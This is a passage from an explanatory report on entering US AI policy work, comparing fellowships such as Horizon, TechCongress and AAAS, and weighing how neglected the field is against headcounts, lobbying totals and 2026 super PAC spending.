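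The ability to write a competent summary is probably losing value fastest. An AI model can condense a 60-page testing report in a minute and, if given details of an upcoming hearing, suggest questions for it. It is less able to replace a congressional aide's relationship with a member, or a private conversation in which staff from another office admit what they would accept. Think tanks may be affected soon, because an aide who once called a researcher for background can now ask a chatbot. Researchers will then need to offer original findings or advice that an official trusts enough to act on.

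The best evidence on junior jobs comes from engineering. MATS Research's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than junior engineers do, because junior engineers often accept badly designed code. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement and interpersonal skills. If policy work follows the same pattern, beginners will have fewer chances to develop that judgement. For example, a legislative correspondent learns what voters care about, and how the member talks about it, by drafting hundreds of replies that AI can now write. Some offices may cut the post, while others may keep it and give correspondents policy work sooner.

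## How do people get their first job in AI policy?

People enter AI policy through internships and junior posts in Congress, election campaigns, graduate school, junior think tank jobs, mid-career moves from technology or law, and policy fellowships. A policy fellowship is a funded, time-limited placement in a government office or think tank, usually with training. It is probably the best route for an engineer or scientist who has a few years of experience but knows nobody in Washington. But fellowships have few places and the larger ones mostly recruit once a year, so applicants need a backup plan.

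### Routes that don't need a fellowship

An internship in Congress is the lowest-commitment way to find out whether the work suits someone. It usually lasts a summer or a semester, and undergraduates can apply. Some universities arrange placements. Ohio State University's *Meet Our 2026 Summer Democracy Fellows* (2026) profiles three students who went to congressional offices from June to August. A good intern may become a staff assistant, and later a legislative assistant with some responsibility for AI. This route doesn't require a technical background, but the first year or two may involve almost no work on AI.

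Think tank interns can work on AI policy from the start. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank that works on technology, advertised for interns on its AI team in *Artificial Intelligence Policy Team Intern* (2026). The interns support the team's research from September to December and can also do some work of their own. They can show that work to their next employer, which helps because hiring for junior research jobs depends heavily on writing samples. A research assistant will probably learn more about AI than a staff assistant, but less about how a bill passes.

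Election campaigns will take almost anyone who works hard, with or without a degree. Campaign staff have a good chance of a junior post in the new office if their candidate wins, but are out of work in November if the candidate loses. The timing is also bad now, because the next regular congressional elections are in November 2028 and the winners won't take office until January 2029. Virginia and New Jersey elect state legislators in 2027, which might suit someone who wants to work on state AI laws.

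Graduate school usually costs the most. Besides paying tuition, a student who spends two years on a policy master's gives up about $123,000 in pay, even if the alternative was a job as a House staff assistant at the median salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people for technology policy, has published a guide to reducing the cost. Its suggestions include negotiating financial aid with universities, applying for government scholarships that students repay with a period of public service, and studying abroad. Horizon also raises the option of a doctorate, which takes longer but often comes with funding. A degree can also help someone qualify for a fellowship, because several programmes count years of graduate study as work experience.

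Mid-career lawyers can apply directly for counsel jobs on committees. Engineers rarely have such an obvious entry point, and many can't afford to quit and look for one. Horizon's Career Accelerator, which runs online from September to May, is partly for such engineers. According to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), it offers money and introductions to people who need support for 3 to 12 months between careers. It also takes graduate students, and experienced policy staff who want to move into AI.

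People who aren't ready to leave their job can try Horizon's three-day workshop in Washington, which covers their travel. Nearly 90% of past attendees said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Some now work at or with CAISI and OSTP, the White House science office. But people who apply are already keen on policy, so they might have taken those jobs without the workshop.

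The executive branch has two faster options for experienced technologists. One is the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which brought in 17 people for a year at 10 agencies in 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. The other is Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which recruited a small group of AI and cybersecurity specialists in July after officials said a shortage of these specialists was slowing the government's response to the latest models. Applications were due less than three weeks after the announcement, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026).

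### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's main programme places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. According to *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job advertisement from early 2026, more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022. Horizon was training another 35 for 2026, its largest cohort so far.

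Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort, which lays out the whole process:

1. **Selection.** Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. The deadline was August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
2. **Training.** From January to March, fellows study part-time and online, so they can keep their current jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work in technology policy.
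3. **Matching.** In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer.
4. **Placement.** Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays them, but the host office decides what they work on and supervises them.

Each Horizon applicant picks one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, can only go to think tanks, for six months. Fellows with more experience get a year. In 2027, Horizon is adding a senior level, also with year-long placements, for people with about 12 years of experience or more. A second term is possible at every level. Applicants don't need policy experience, but they do need to show that they know their technology, through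 work, courses, research or serious self-study.

In the 2026 cohort, fellows earned $113,000 a year and junior fellows earned at an annual rate of $75,000. For 2027 the figures are $130,000 and $78,000, with $190,000 or more for senior fellows. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. If the junior figure is still an annual rate, a six-month placement pays about $39,000.

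A Horizon fellow on $130,000 earns more than the median House legislative director and about 60% more than the median legislative assistant. That salary makes the move easier for a software engineer. But a fellow who then takes an ordinary job in a member's office will probably face a large pay cut, just as Horizon's support ends.

Private money pays for these salaries. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported that Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy. Some critics call this arrangement a conflict of interest.

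### TechCongress and AAAS

The table compares Horizon with the main alternatives.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 6 or 12 months, renewable | $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000+ (2027) | Specialists at any career stage, including students |
| TechCongress | 10 or 12 months | Annual rate of $78,000 or $100,600 (2027) | People with technical knowledge and at least two years' experience |
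| AAAS | 1 year | $88,992 for physicists in Congress | Scientists with doctorates, experienced engineers with master's degrees |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 | Anyone with the right to work in the US |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 3 months | $15,000 or $22,000 (2026) | Professionals moving into AI policy |
| FAI | 8 weeks, part-time | $1,500 | Conservative policy professionals in Washington |

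TechCongress, a nonprofit that takes no corporate money, places technologists only in Congress. Its call for 2027 offers a higher stipend to people with at least eight years of work or graduate study (TechCongress, 2026). Applicants must be US citizens, although its *Application & Fellowship Resources* makes an exception for people eligible for DACA, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children. Fellows spend three weeks learning about procedure, memos and investigations, then three weeks talking to offices that might host them.

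TechCongress sought up to 20 fellows for January 2026, half for each party, and placed 15. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee. Nine of the 15 job descriptions mention AI, and none mentions catastrophic risk. Some of the posts still matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. Alexander Koch, for example, works on export controls and semiconductors for the Republican majority on House Foreign Affairs. But another fellow works mainly on consumer privacy, and another on making Appropriations proceedings more efficient. Applicants motivated by AI risk should therefore think hard about which offices to approach during those three weeks.

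TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their time in Congress. It judges success more by what fellows learn and whether they know what to do next.

Many TechCongress fellows arrive with no government experience, and recent cohorts have included journalists, economists and geneticists, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* by Khan, who manages recruitment for the program. Khan doesn't forbid applicants to use AI for their essays, but says that reviewers notice when a model has written the personal parts and that every other applicant has access to the same models.

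The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a far larger and older programme, which began in 1973. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Only six belonged to its AI group in Congress. Scientists have been able to apply directly to that group since the 2026–27 round, according to the Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Partner societies sponsor some of the other congressional places. The stipend in the table is for one of these, a fellowship funded by physicists' organisations and described in APS's *Congressional Science Fellowship*.

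AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State among the agencies for 2026–27. A fellow could therefore work near the government's testing of AI models, but could just as easily spend the year on fisheries or veterans' health.

### Research fellowships and courses for people already in Washington

The GovAI and Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) programmes pay people to research AI policy for three months with an experienced supervisor, but don't place them in government. GovAI's summer fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a project, which might become a report or an op-ed. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* ran from June 8 to August 28 and was open to promising undergraduates as well as people changing careers. Noncitizens can apply if they already have the right to work in the US. IAPS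 lets fellows work remotely, so it is one of the few options for people who can't move to Washington.

Applying takes some effort. According to *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, GovAI's next round uses a written application, a 20-minute automated reasoning test, a paid work test, then an interview and references. Three months is also a short time to find the next job. These programmes best suit people who need published work and a few referees before applying for something longer.

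Conservative and market-oriented programmes mostly serve people who already have policy jobs. Fellows in FAI's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* meet once a week for eight weeks, attend a weekend retreat and write a short memo. They don't need a technical background. FAI called the programme the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship before adopting "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

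Of the 38 past and current fellows listed for FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, 15 worked in Congress, including three on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. Others worked at the Heritage Foundation, the State Department and the Executive Office of the President. FAI probably didn't get most of them those jobs, since it recruits people who are already in Washington. But it did give a senator's legislative correspondent two months of discussions about chips and national security with people who might later hire them.

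The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, runs an even more restrictive program, the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which meets on six Thursday evenings and accepts only congressional policy staff. GovAI runs a free part-time course for people in US policy jobs of any kind. None of these will get an outsider hired, but they make the junior congressional route more attractive. A staff assistant who completes one could become the person in the office who handles AI, without waiting for a fellowship or paying for a degree.

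### Closures and deadlines

The most important closure since 2025 is that of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which for decades brought people with advanced degrees into the civil service. Trump ordered its end on February 19, 2025, and the programme cancelled its events and that year's applications the same day (*Termination of the PMF Program*, 2025). *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (Fields and Fernando, 2025) describes an economist who had moved for the job, a housing advocate who lost her job just before buying a first home, and a semifinalist who never got to start. For a student who wants to work in an agency, the closure removes one of the best reasons to get a policy master's.

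Deadlines are a more immediate problem for anyone who decides to enter the field in December 2026. Horizon, TechCongress and FAI have all closed their 2027 rounds. TechCongress will reopen in summer 2027 for fellows who start in January 2028. If Horizon keeps to its usual calendar, people who apply in August 2027 won't start work until summer 2028. Congressional offices are hiring now for January. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within a few years should probably apply for those jobs first, and treat a fellowship as a way to move up later.

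### How hard is it to get in?

TechCongress gives the clearest figures. *The Selections Process for our June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellowship* reports that it received more than 200 applications and invited 35 to 40 people to a first interview and 15 to 20 to a second. More than 90% of applicants therefore did not reach the second interview. The University of Chicago's new fellowship for graduates with quantitative training was even harder to get into, choosing 15 people from nearly 800, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Fifteen elite students selected inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows* (2026).

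Horizon's call for 2027 doesn't include the number of applicants. With 35 places, only 350 applicants would bring the acceptance rate down to 10%, so the true rate is probably lower. Horizon advertises a matching rate of "nearly 100%", which applicants can easily misread because it covers only people who have already won a place.

### What placement rates can and can't show

The matching rate is high, so someone who leaves a job for Horizon or TechCongress is very unlikely to end up without a host office. TechCongress has never had a fellow who failed to find one. But the rate is weak evidence that offices value fellows highly, because the fellowship pays the salary, and an office with eight people in Washington would accept a lot of free help that it wouldn't pay for.

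What fellows do afterwards is better evidence, because somebody then has to pay them. In mid-2025, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said in *2026 Horizon Fellowship* that 100% of its alumni had gone on to policy jobs, public service or graduate school. A year later, it claimed that over 90% had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. The apparent fall may only reflect the new wording, which leaves out graduate school. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, used the 100% figure in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its case for donating to Horizon.

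TechCongress's figures also depend on what "public sector" means. TechCongress describes over two-thirds of its fellows as staying in the "public sector". In its advice to applicants, it says that about a third stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy. These figures agree only if the public sector includes nonprofits. A reader who took "public sector" to mean government would overestimate the number who stay in government by a factor of two.

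Even a clear figure couldn't show how much the fellowship itself helped, because fellows already wanted policy careers enough to apply and were then chosen over most other applicants. TechCongress's selection criteria in 2023 included an applicant's "likelihood to stay in Congress". A programme that selects for this will have a good retention rate even if it doesn't help people stay.

The evidence lacks a comparison with similar people who didn't get in. Suppose that 90% of Horizon fellows work in policy two years later, but so do 75% of the finalists whom Horizon narrowly rejected. In a cohort of 35, about 32 fellows would be working in policy, but the fellowship would have added only about five people to the field. It might also have helped the other fellows get better jobs, or get them sooner, which this count would miss.

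TechCongress could study this fairly easily because it already scores its applicants. It could compare the later careers of people just above and just below the cutoff, who should be similar. With only about 15 fellows a year, it would have to combine several years of data to learn much.

There is some less direct evidence that Congress values these fellows. In its *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), TechCongress said that Congress had hired a number of its alumni, and that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, had written a fellowship modelled on TechCongress into the annual defense bill. Members rarely copy a programme they find useless, though this doesn't show how many of the fellows would have reached Congress some other way.

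### Two careers

TechCongress lists Anna Lenhart, a technologist new to Congress, as a 2020 fellow with the House antitrust subcommittee. Lenhart joined the Democratic majority's investigation of the four big technology companies while it was under way. The fellowship led to several years of work in Congress, as TechCongress hopes its fellowships will. But the public record doesn't show which of the investigation's questions or documents were Lenhart's, and this is one of the more striking cases, rather than a typical one, among the nearly 140 people TechCongress has placed since 2015.

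Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, reached a Republican White House by writing about AI policy in public. Anyone can try this route, since writing costs little and doesn't require permission. But it depends heavily on luck, because officials have to read and like the work, and their party has to be in power. Lenhart's route, which had an application form and a stipend, gave someone without Ball's readership a way to start.

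## Is US AI policy still neglected?

How neglected a problem is depends on how much effort already goes to it relative to its size, not on how many people would like to work on it. AI policy could therefore be neglected even if hundreds of people compete for a few dozen fellowships. The argument is that if effort has diminishing returns, an extra worker achieves most where few people already work. For example, the first researcher to study how inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty can choose the most important question and may learn something useful within a month, while the hundredth has to find a question the others missed.

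### The logarithmic model

People who compare problems in this way often assume that value grows with the logarithm of resources:

$$V = S \ln R$$

Here *R* is the number of people (or dollars) already at work, and *S* is the scale of the problem, including how readily it yields to effort. The value of a little more effort is the slope of that curve:

$$\frac{dV}{dR} = \frac{S}{R}$$

The value of an extra worker is therefore proportional to scale divided by resources. If *S* is 1,000 points, one more person adds about 10 points in a field of 100 people, but only about 2 points in a field of 500. If the scale also grows fivefold, one more person in the larger field adds about 10 points again.

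This is a reasonable starting point for research, but its assumptions often fail in policy work, some of which has thresholds. For example, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so winning the 60th vote is worth far more than winning the 30th. If a neglected campaign has no realistic hope of getting past 40 votes, an extra organiser may achieve almost nothing.

Opposition changes the calculation even more. Suppose the chance of winning a policy fight equals one side's share of all the people working on it. With 100 supporters and 300 opponents, the supporters have a 25% chance, and one more supporter adds about 0.19 percentage points. With 100 supporters and 3,000 opponents, one more adds only 0.03 points, about a sixth as much. When one side is heavily outnumbered, a new supporter's effect depends mainly on the size of the other side, so joining a small group brings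 almost no extra benefit. Opponents can also respond by hiring more people.

A third problem is that the number of positions is fixed. If 200 people aim for 20 senior AI policy positions, each has on average a 10% chance of getting one. If 400 people aim for them, the chance falls to 5%, and there are still only 20 officials. The extra 200 people help only if some of them would do the job better than the people who would otherwise have got it.

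### Where 80,000 Hours sees neglect

In *Working in US AI policy*, 80,000 Hours claimed that the work was neglected at three levels:

- **AI safety as a whole.** Few people worked on the safety and governance of advanced AI, compared with the size of the problem.
- **Policy within AI safety.** The field had historically paid less attention to policy than to technical research.
- **Government within policy.** Work inside key governments, such as those of the US and China, was more neglected than work at the top AI companies.

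The charity accepted that AI policy has diminishing returns and could stop being a top option if enough people entered. When it revised the article in 2023, it thought this point was still a long way off. It gave no exact threshold, but it named targets of about 200 people trying for senior government posts and an academic field of dozens or perhaps hundreds of people studying AI policy with a focus on catastrophic risks.

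### How many people work on it?

The best public headcount is in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and used their websites to estimate how many full-time equivalents each had (two people who spend half their time on AI safety count as one). The estimate for September 2025 was 489 full-time equivalents at 45 non-technical organisations (those working on policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy) worldwide, compared with about 100 in 2022.

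Much of that work has little to do with US policy. The largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50. The table below sorts McAleese's list by where each organisation is mainly based and what it mainly does. Both classifications are judgement calls, since several groups work in more than one country.

| Part of the list | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All non-technical organisations | 489 | 100% |
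| Mainly based in the US | about 180 | 37% |
| US groups that mainly do US policy or advocacy | about 73 | 15% |
| US government | 10 | 2% |

The 73 people work at eight organisations: Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute, CAISI, Encode, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Policy Institute. The other US groups mostly do forecasting, general research or grantmaking. The 10 government staff are all at CAISI, so the count excludes all congressional aides and export control officials.

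#### Objections to the count

Readers of McAleese's post thought its estimates were too high in some respects and too low in others. One, who works at a technical research centre in Berkeley, objected that the post counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while many academics do relevant work without using the label. McAleese had listed 10 people at this reader's centre, but the reader put the figure at about 18. Others said that dozens of organisations were missing, especially in China.

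The omissions matter for the US too, because RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, LawAI and the Horizon Institute are not among the 45. Anthropic's policy team is also missing, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have 10 people on the list.

Overcounting is also a problem. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said its 25 people covered a very broad range of AI ethics and humanities topics, and perhaps a quarter of the work was on the governance of transformative AI. That would cut the entry from 25 to about 6. The same researcher expected similar errors for other broad institutes. McAleese agreed that some of the fractions were probably too high, and that the count missed people who divide their time between AI safety and other work.

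Allowing for both kinds of error, 150 to 400 people seems a fair guess for how many were working on US AI policy in late 2025 because of AI's largest risks. The guess leaves out most government employees, since nobody knows how many of them have this motive. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the worldwide field kept adding about 130 people a year, as McAleese's two estimates imply, it would have around 650 by now.

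#### Did the field really grow fivefold?

Probably not. Only 195 of the 489 people work at organisations that opened in 2023 or later. The other 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese estimated that the whole field had 100 people. Either those older organisations roughly tripled in size, or the 2022 estimate missed a lot of people. McAleese noted in a comment that the newer model gives higher figures for earlier years than the old one.

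If the older organisations haven't grown at all, the field has grown by two-thirds since 2022. The true figure is presumably somewhere between that and fivefold. On the logarithmic model, an extra person would now add between 20% and 60% of what they added in 2022, if the problem's scale had stayed the same. That seems very unlikely, because governments are now writing rules for frontier AI and there are bills to improve or defeat. If these changes have doubled the value of a given amount of effort, an extra person would add between 40% and 120% of what they added in 2022, depending on how much the field has grown.

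#### What the counts mean for each level

AI safety as a whole still looks neglected. McAleese counted about 1,100 people working on it worldwide, in technical and non-technical roles. At a rough $200,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $220 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which was about $41 billion according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

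Policy has lost most of its neglectedness advantage over technical research. McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical people and 100 non-technical people in 2022. If the two kinds of work were equally important, the logarithmic model made an extra policy person worth three times as much as an extra technical one. By 2025 the estimates were 620 and 489, and the advantage had shrunk to about 27%. That is well within the error of the headcounts, and too small a reason for a good machine learning researcher who would be a mediocre lobbyist to switch.

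McAleese's list has 75 non-technical people at the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute, but only 10 at the US government's CAISI. The US federal government has jurisdiction over the leading AI companies, so this difference supports the claim that US government work is unusually neglected. So does the finding that no House member appeared to have a personal staffer who works only on AI. But a low headcount may reflect a small budget more than a shortage of willing people.

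The academic target, one of the charity's two, may already have been met, at least nominally. McAleese found 45 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. However, anyone can add the tag, and many of these researchers may study bias or copyright rather than catastrophic risk.

### How many lobbyists are on the other side?

Far more people try to influence AI policy for their employers or clients. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted them for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation. They searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported such work at least once in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

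One lobbyist can work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82%. The other 18% included universities and unions as well as advocacy groups, so only a fraction of that share was about safety. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48).

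Public Citizen's 3,570 lobbyists and McAleese's 489 people were counted differently, so the figures don't show that safety advocates are outnumbered seven to one. McAleese tried to count full-time equivalents worldwide, while Public Citizen included any American lobbyist whose disclosures mentioned AI even once in a year. The American Hospital Association, for example, had 28 AI lobbyists, any of whom might spend a week on rules for diagnostic software and the rest of the year on Medicare payments.

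If the average lobbyist on the list spent a tenth of their time on AI, the 3,570 would amount to roughly 360 people working full-time. Spending gives a similar figure. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. If a full-time lobbyist costs $400,000 a year, that would pay for about 325. The tenth and the $400,000 are both guesses, so the close agreement between the two estimates is partly luck.

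About 290 of those 360 would be working for corporate clients, roughly four times the 73 people at US policy and advocacy groups on McAleese's list. This is fairly close to the earlier example with 300 opponents, in which an extra supporter still made a noticeable difference.

However, many of the 290 aren't opponents. Walmart and Netflix each had around 30 AI lobbyists, but neither has an obvious reason to care whether Congress makes developers test if their models can help with bioweapons. Opposition is probably strongest to rules that would impose costs on many industries, such as broad liability for harm from AI, and weaker to rules for a handful of frontier AI companies. On a narrow technical question, such as which security breaches a company must report, there may be only a few well-prepared people on each side.

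### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

Lobbying has grown further this year. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more on lobbying in the first quarter than ever before. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million that quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

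In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

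These totals cover all of each company's lobbying, not just its work on AI. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy. Some of the lobbying also didn't oppose regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and AI safety standards, among other issues, and the company's draft bill showed how hard it can be to tell whether such work supports or opposes regulation.

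POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration about lobbying, and it was wrong about the 2026 elections, in which groups that wanted more regulation outspent their opponents.

Two super PAC networks did much of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table combines figures from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

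| | Lighter regulation | Stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (with limits on use), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Funds | About $100 million at launch in August 2025 | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 |
| Spent on or against Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million |
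| All AI super PACs on this side, to November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for the House. According to Sledge, the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. The $21.3 million is slightly less than the figures in the table. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

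Gage's $44.4 million total combines AI safety groups with what she calls AI populists, a separate faction with its own donors and aims. Her figures come from federal filings, so they probably miss much of the money in state politics. Meta, for example, funds super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Stan cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, compared with Gage's $72.3 million.

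Leading the Future launched with a $100 million fund and had just over $20 million left after the election. The difference of nearly $80 million is much more than the $27.9 million in federal super PAC spending. Some of the money may have gone elsewhere, or some of the $100 million may have been pledges.

Some of the money for stronger regulation comes from the AI industry itself. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend it on elections. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the big AI donors, including OpenAI, that have together given more than $180 million to political groups. Some of Public First Action's donors are unknown to the public because it is a 501(c)(4) group and doesn't have to name them all, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* complains.

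The two networks' fundraising also shows how opposition undermines the logarithmic model. Public First started as a response to Leading the Future. Its organisers told Axios that a late fundraising surge of $20 million in ten days reflected a backlash against the other side's spending. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could. If donations to each side prompt more donations to the other, an extra million dollars may change the balance by much less than a million.

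Charitable spending on policy staff is much smaller than election spending. About 160 of the people on McAleese's list work at American nonprofits and universities. At $200,000 each, they would cost $32 million a year, less than half of what Public First Action raised in its first months. A donor choosing between election advertising and think tank salaries could reasonably conclude that the salaries are now more neglected.

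### Research or advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, argued in a series of posts in 2025 that the field employed too many researchers and too few advocates. Another good paper adds very little unless somebody also visits congressional offices, finds a sponsor for its proposal and keeps asking Congress to adopt it.

Dickens came to a similar view after reviewing 34 areas of work.

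McAleese's categories fit this argument. The US organisations that McAleese labelled "research" have about 83 people, and those labelled "advocacy" have 25. On the logarithmic model, if the two kinds of work are equally important, an extra advocate is worth more than three extra researchers. But the labels are rough. McAleese put Encode, which campaigns for AI bills, under "governance", and Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away money, under "research". Moving Encode's 7 people to advocacy and removing Open Philanthropy's 15 leaves 68 researchers and 32 advocates, a ratio of about two to one.

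Tax rules on lobbying cause part of the imbalance, because they make research easier for foundations to fund, whatever it achieves. This supports Green-Lowe's argument, since it suggests that donors didn't set the ratio by comparing what each kind of work achieves.

The main counterargument, which Brundage made in 2017, is that advocates need something worth advocating. This argument is weaker now that Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to a count that POGO cites. But many details are unsettled. For example, nobody has shown how to write a threshold for dangerous models that will still make sense in five years, and an advocate who gets a bad threshold into law may make things worse.

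Research and lobbying also depend on each other, so counting the people in each can be misleading. In the week Anthropic's draft bill leaked, ten more researchers would have helped little without people to use their findings, and so would ten more lobbyists who couldn't identify the problems in the text.

Green-Lowe's argument is also weaker now than when he made it. Public First launched later in 2025 and raised more money within a year than all the US researchers on McAleese's list would cost. However, the advocacy he meant was visiting offices, not election advertising. A super PAC can help elect a sympathetic senator, but somebody still has to persuade the senator's legislative assistant after the election, and that work seems to have remained neglected.

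The main bottleneck may be implementation in agencies and committees, so people who want to work inside government may be wrong to see their choice as one between research and advocacy. McAleese's list has 10 people at the US agency that tests AI models, fewer than at almost any large research group on the list.

### What is actually scarce?

When people call AI policy "talent-constrained" or "neglected", they may mean that too few suitable people want the jobs, that too few employers can hire, or that the work as a whole gets too little money. The difference matters to someone choosing a career, because a new entrant adds a worker to the field if employers have vacancies they can't fill. If good candidates outnumber posts, the entrant mainly replaces another candidate, and a donor who funds a new post might achieve more.

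80,000 Hours argued in 2019 that AI policy was short of people. Senior staff in governments and AI companies said they struggled to find experienced AI talent, and speakers at every national security and technology conference the charity had attended complained about the government's lack of expertise. Even then, the charity thought much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists. It also suggested that government jobs attract less competition than equally influential jobs in industry, because many people care more about pay and freedom than influence.

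Applicant numbers are evidence against a general shortage of people today, since programmes such as TechCongress reject most applicants. But a low acceptance rate can exaggerate the surplus. If 200 people each applied to the same ten programmes, and each programme had 20 places, every programme would accept only 10% of its applicants even though there were enough places for everybody. Many applicants may also be unsuitable. To measure the surplus properly, programmes would have to pool their lists and count the people they thought good enough but had no room for.

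The shortage of people with policy experience looks real, judging by what employers told Barnes and MATS Research. More graduates applying for fellowships won't fix this quickly, because experience takes years to gain. The shortage may get worse for a while, since the few experienced people have to train the newcomers.

The main shortage in Congress seems to be of funded posts for AI specialists, since offices readily host fellows whose salaries somebody else pays but rarely pay for a specialist of their own. A fellowship that pays for another specialist eases this shortage, as would an appropriator who raised office budgets, but a software engineer who applies for an ordinary legislative assistant job does not.

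CAISI is short of money for staff and computing power, so a hundred excellent applicants wouldn't let it test twice as many models. An Appropriations Committee aide who got its budget doubled could add more testers than a recruitment drive would.

Competition also varies by place. 80,000 Hours describes White House jobs as among the hardest to get and state-level AI policy as "less saturated". For a newcomer with no strong ties to Washington, a job with a state legislator in Sacramento or Albany is probably a better option than the national headcounts suggest, although in California the legislator will also hear from groups that Meta funds.

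## What does political science show about the influence of staff, experts and lobbyists?

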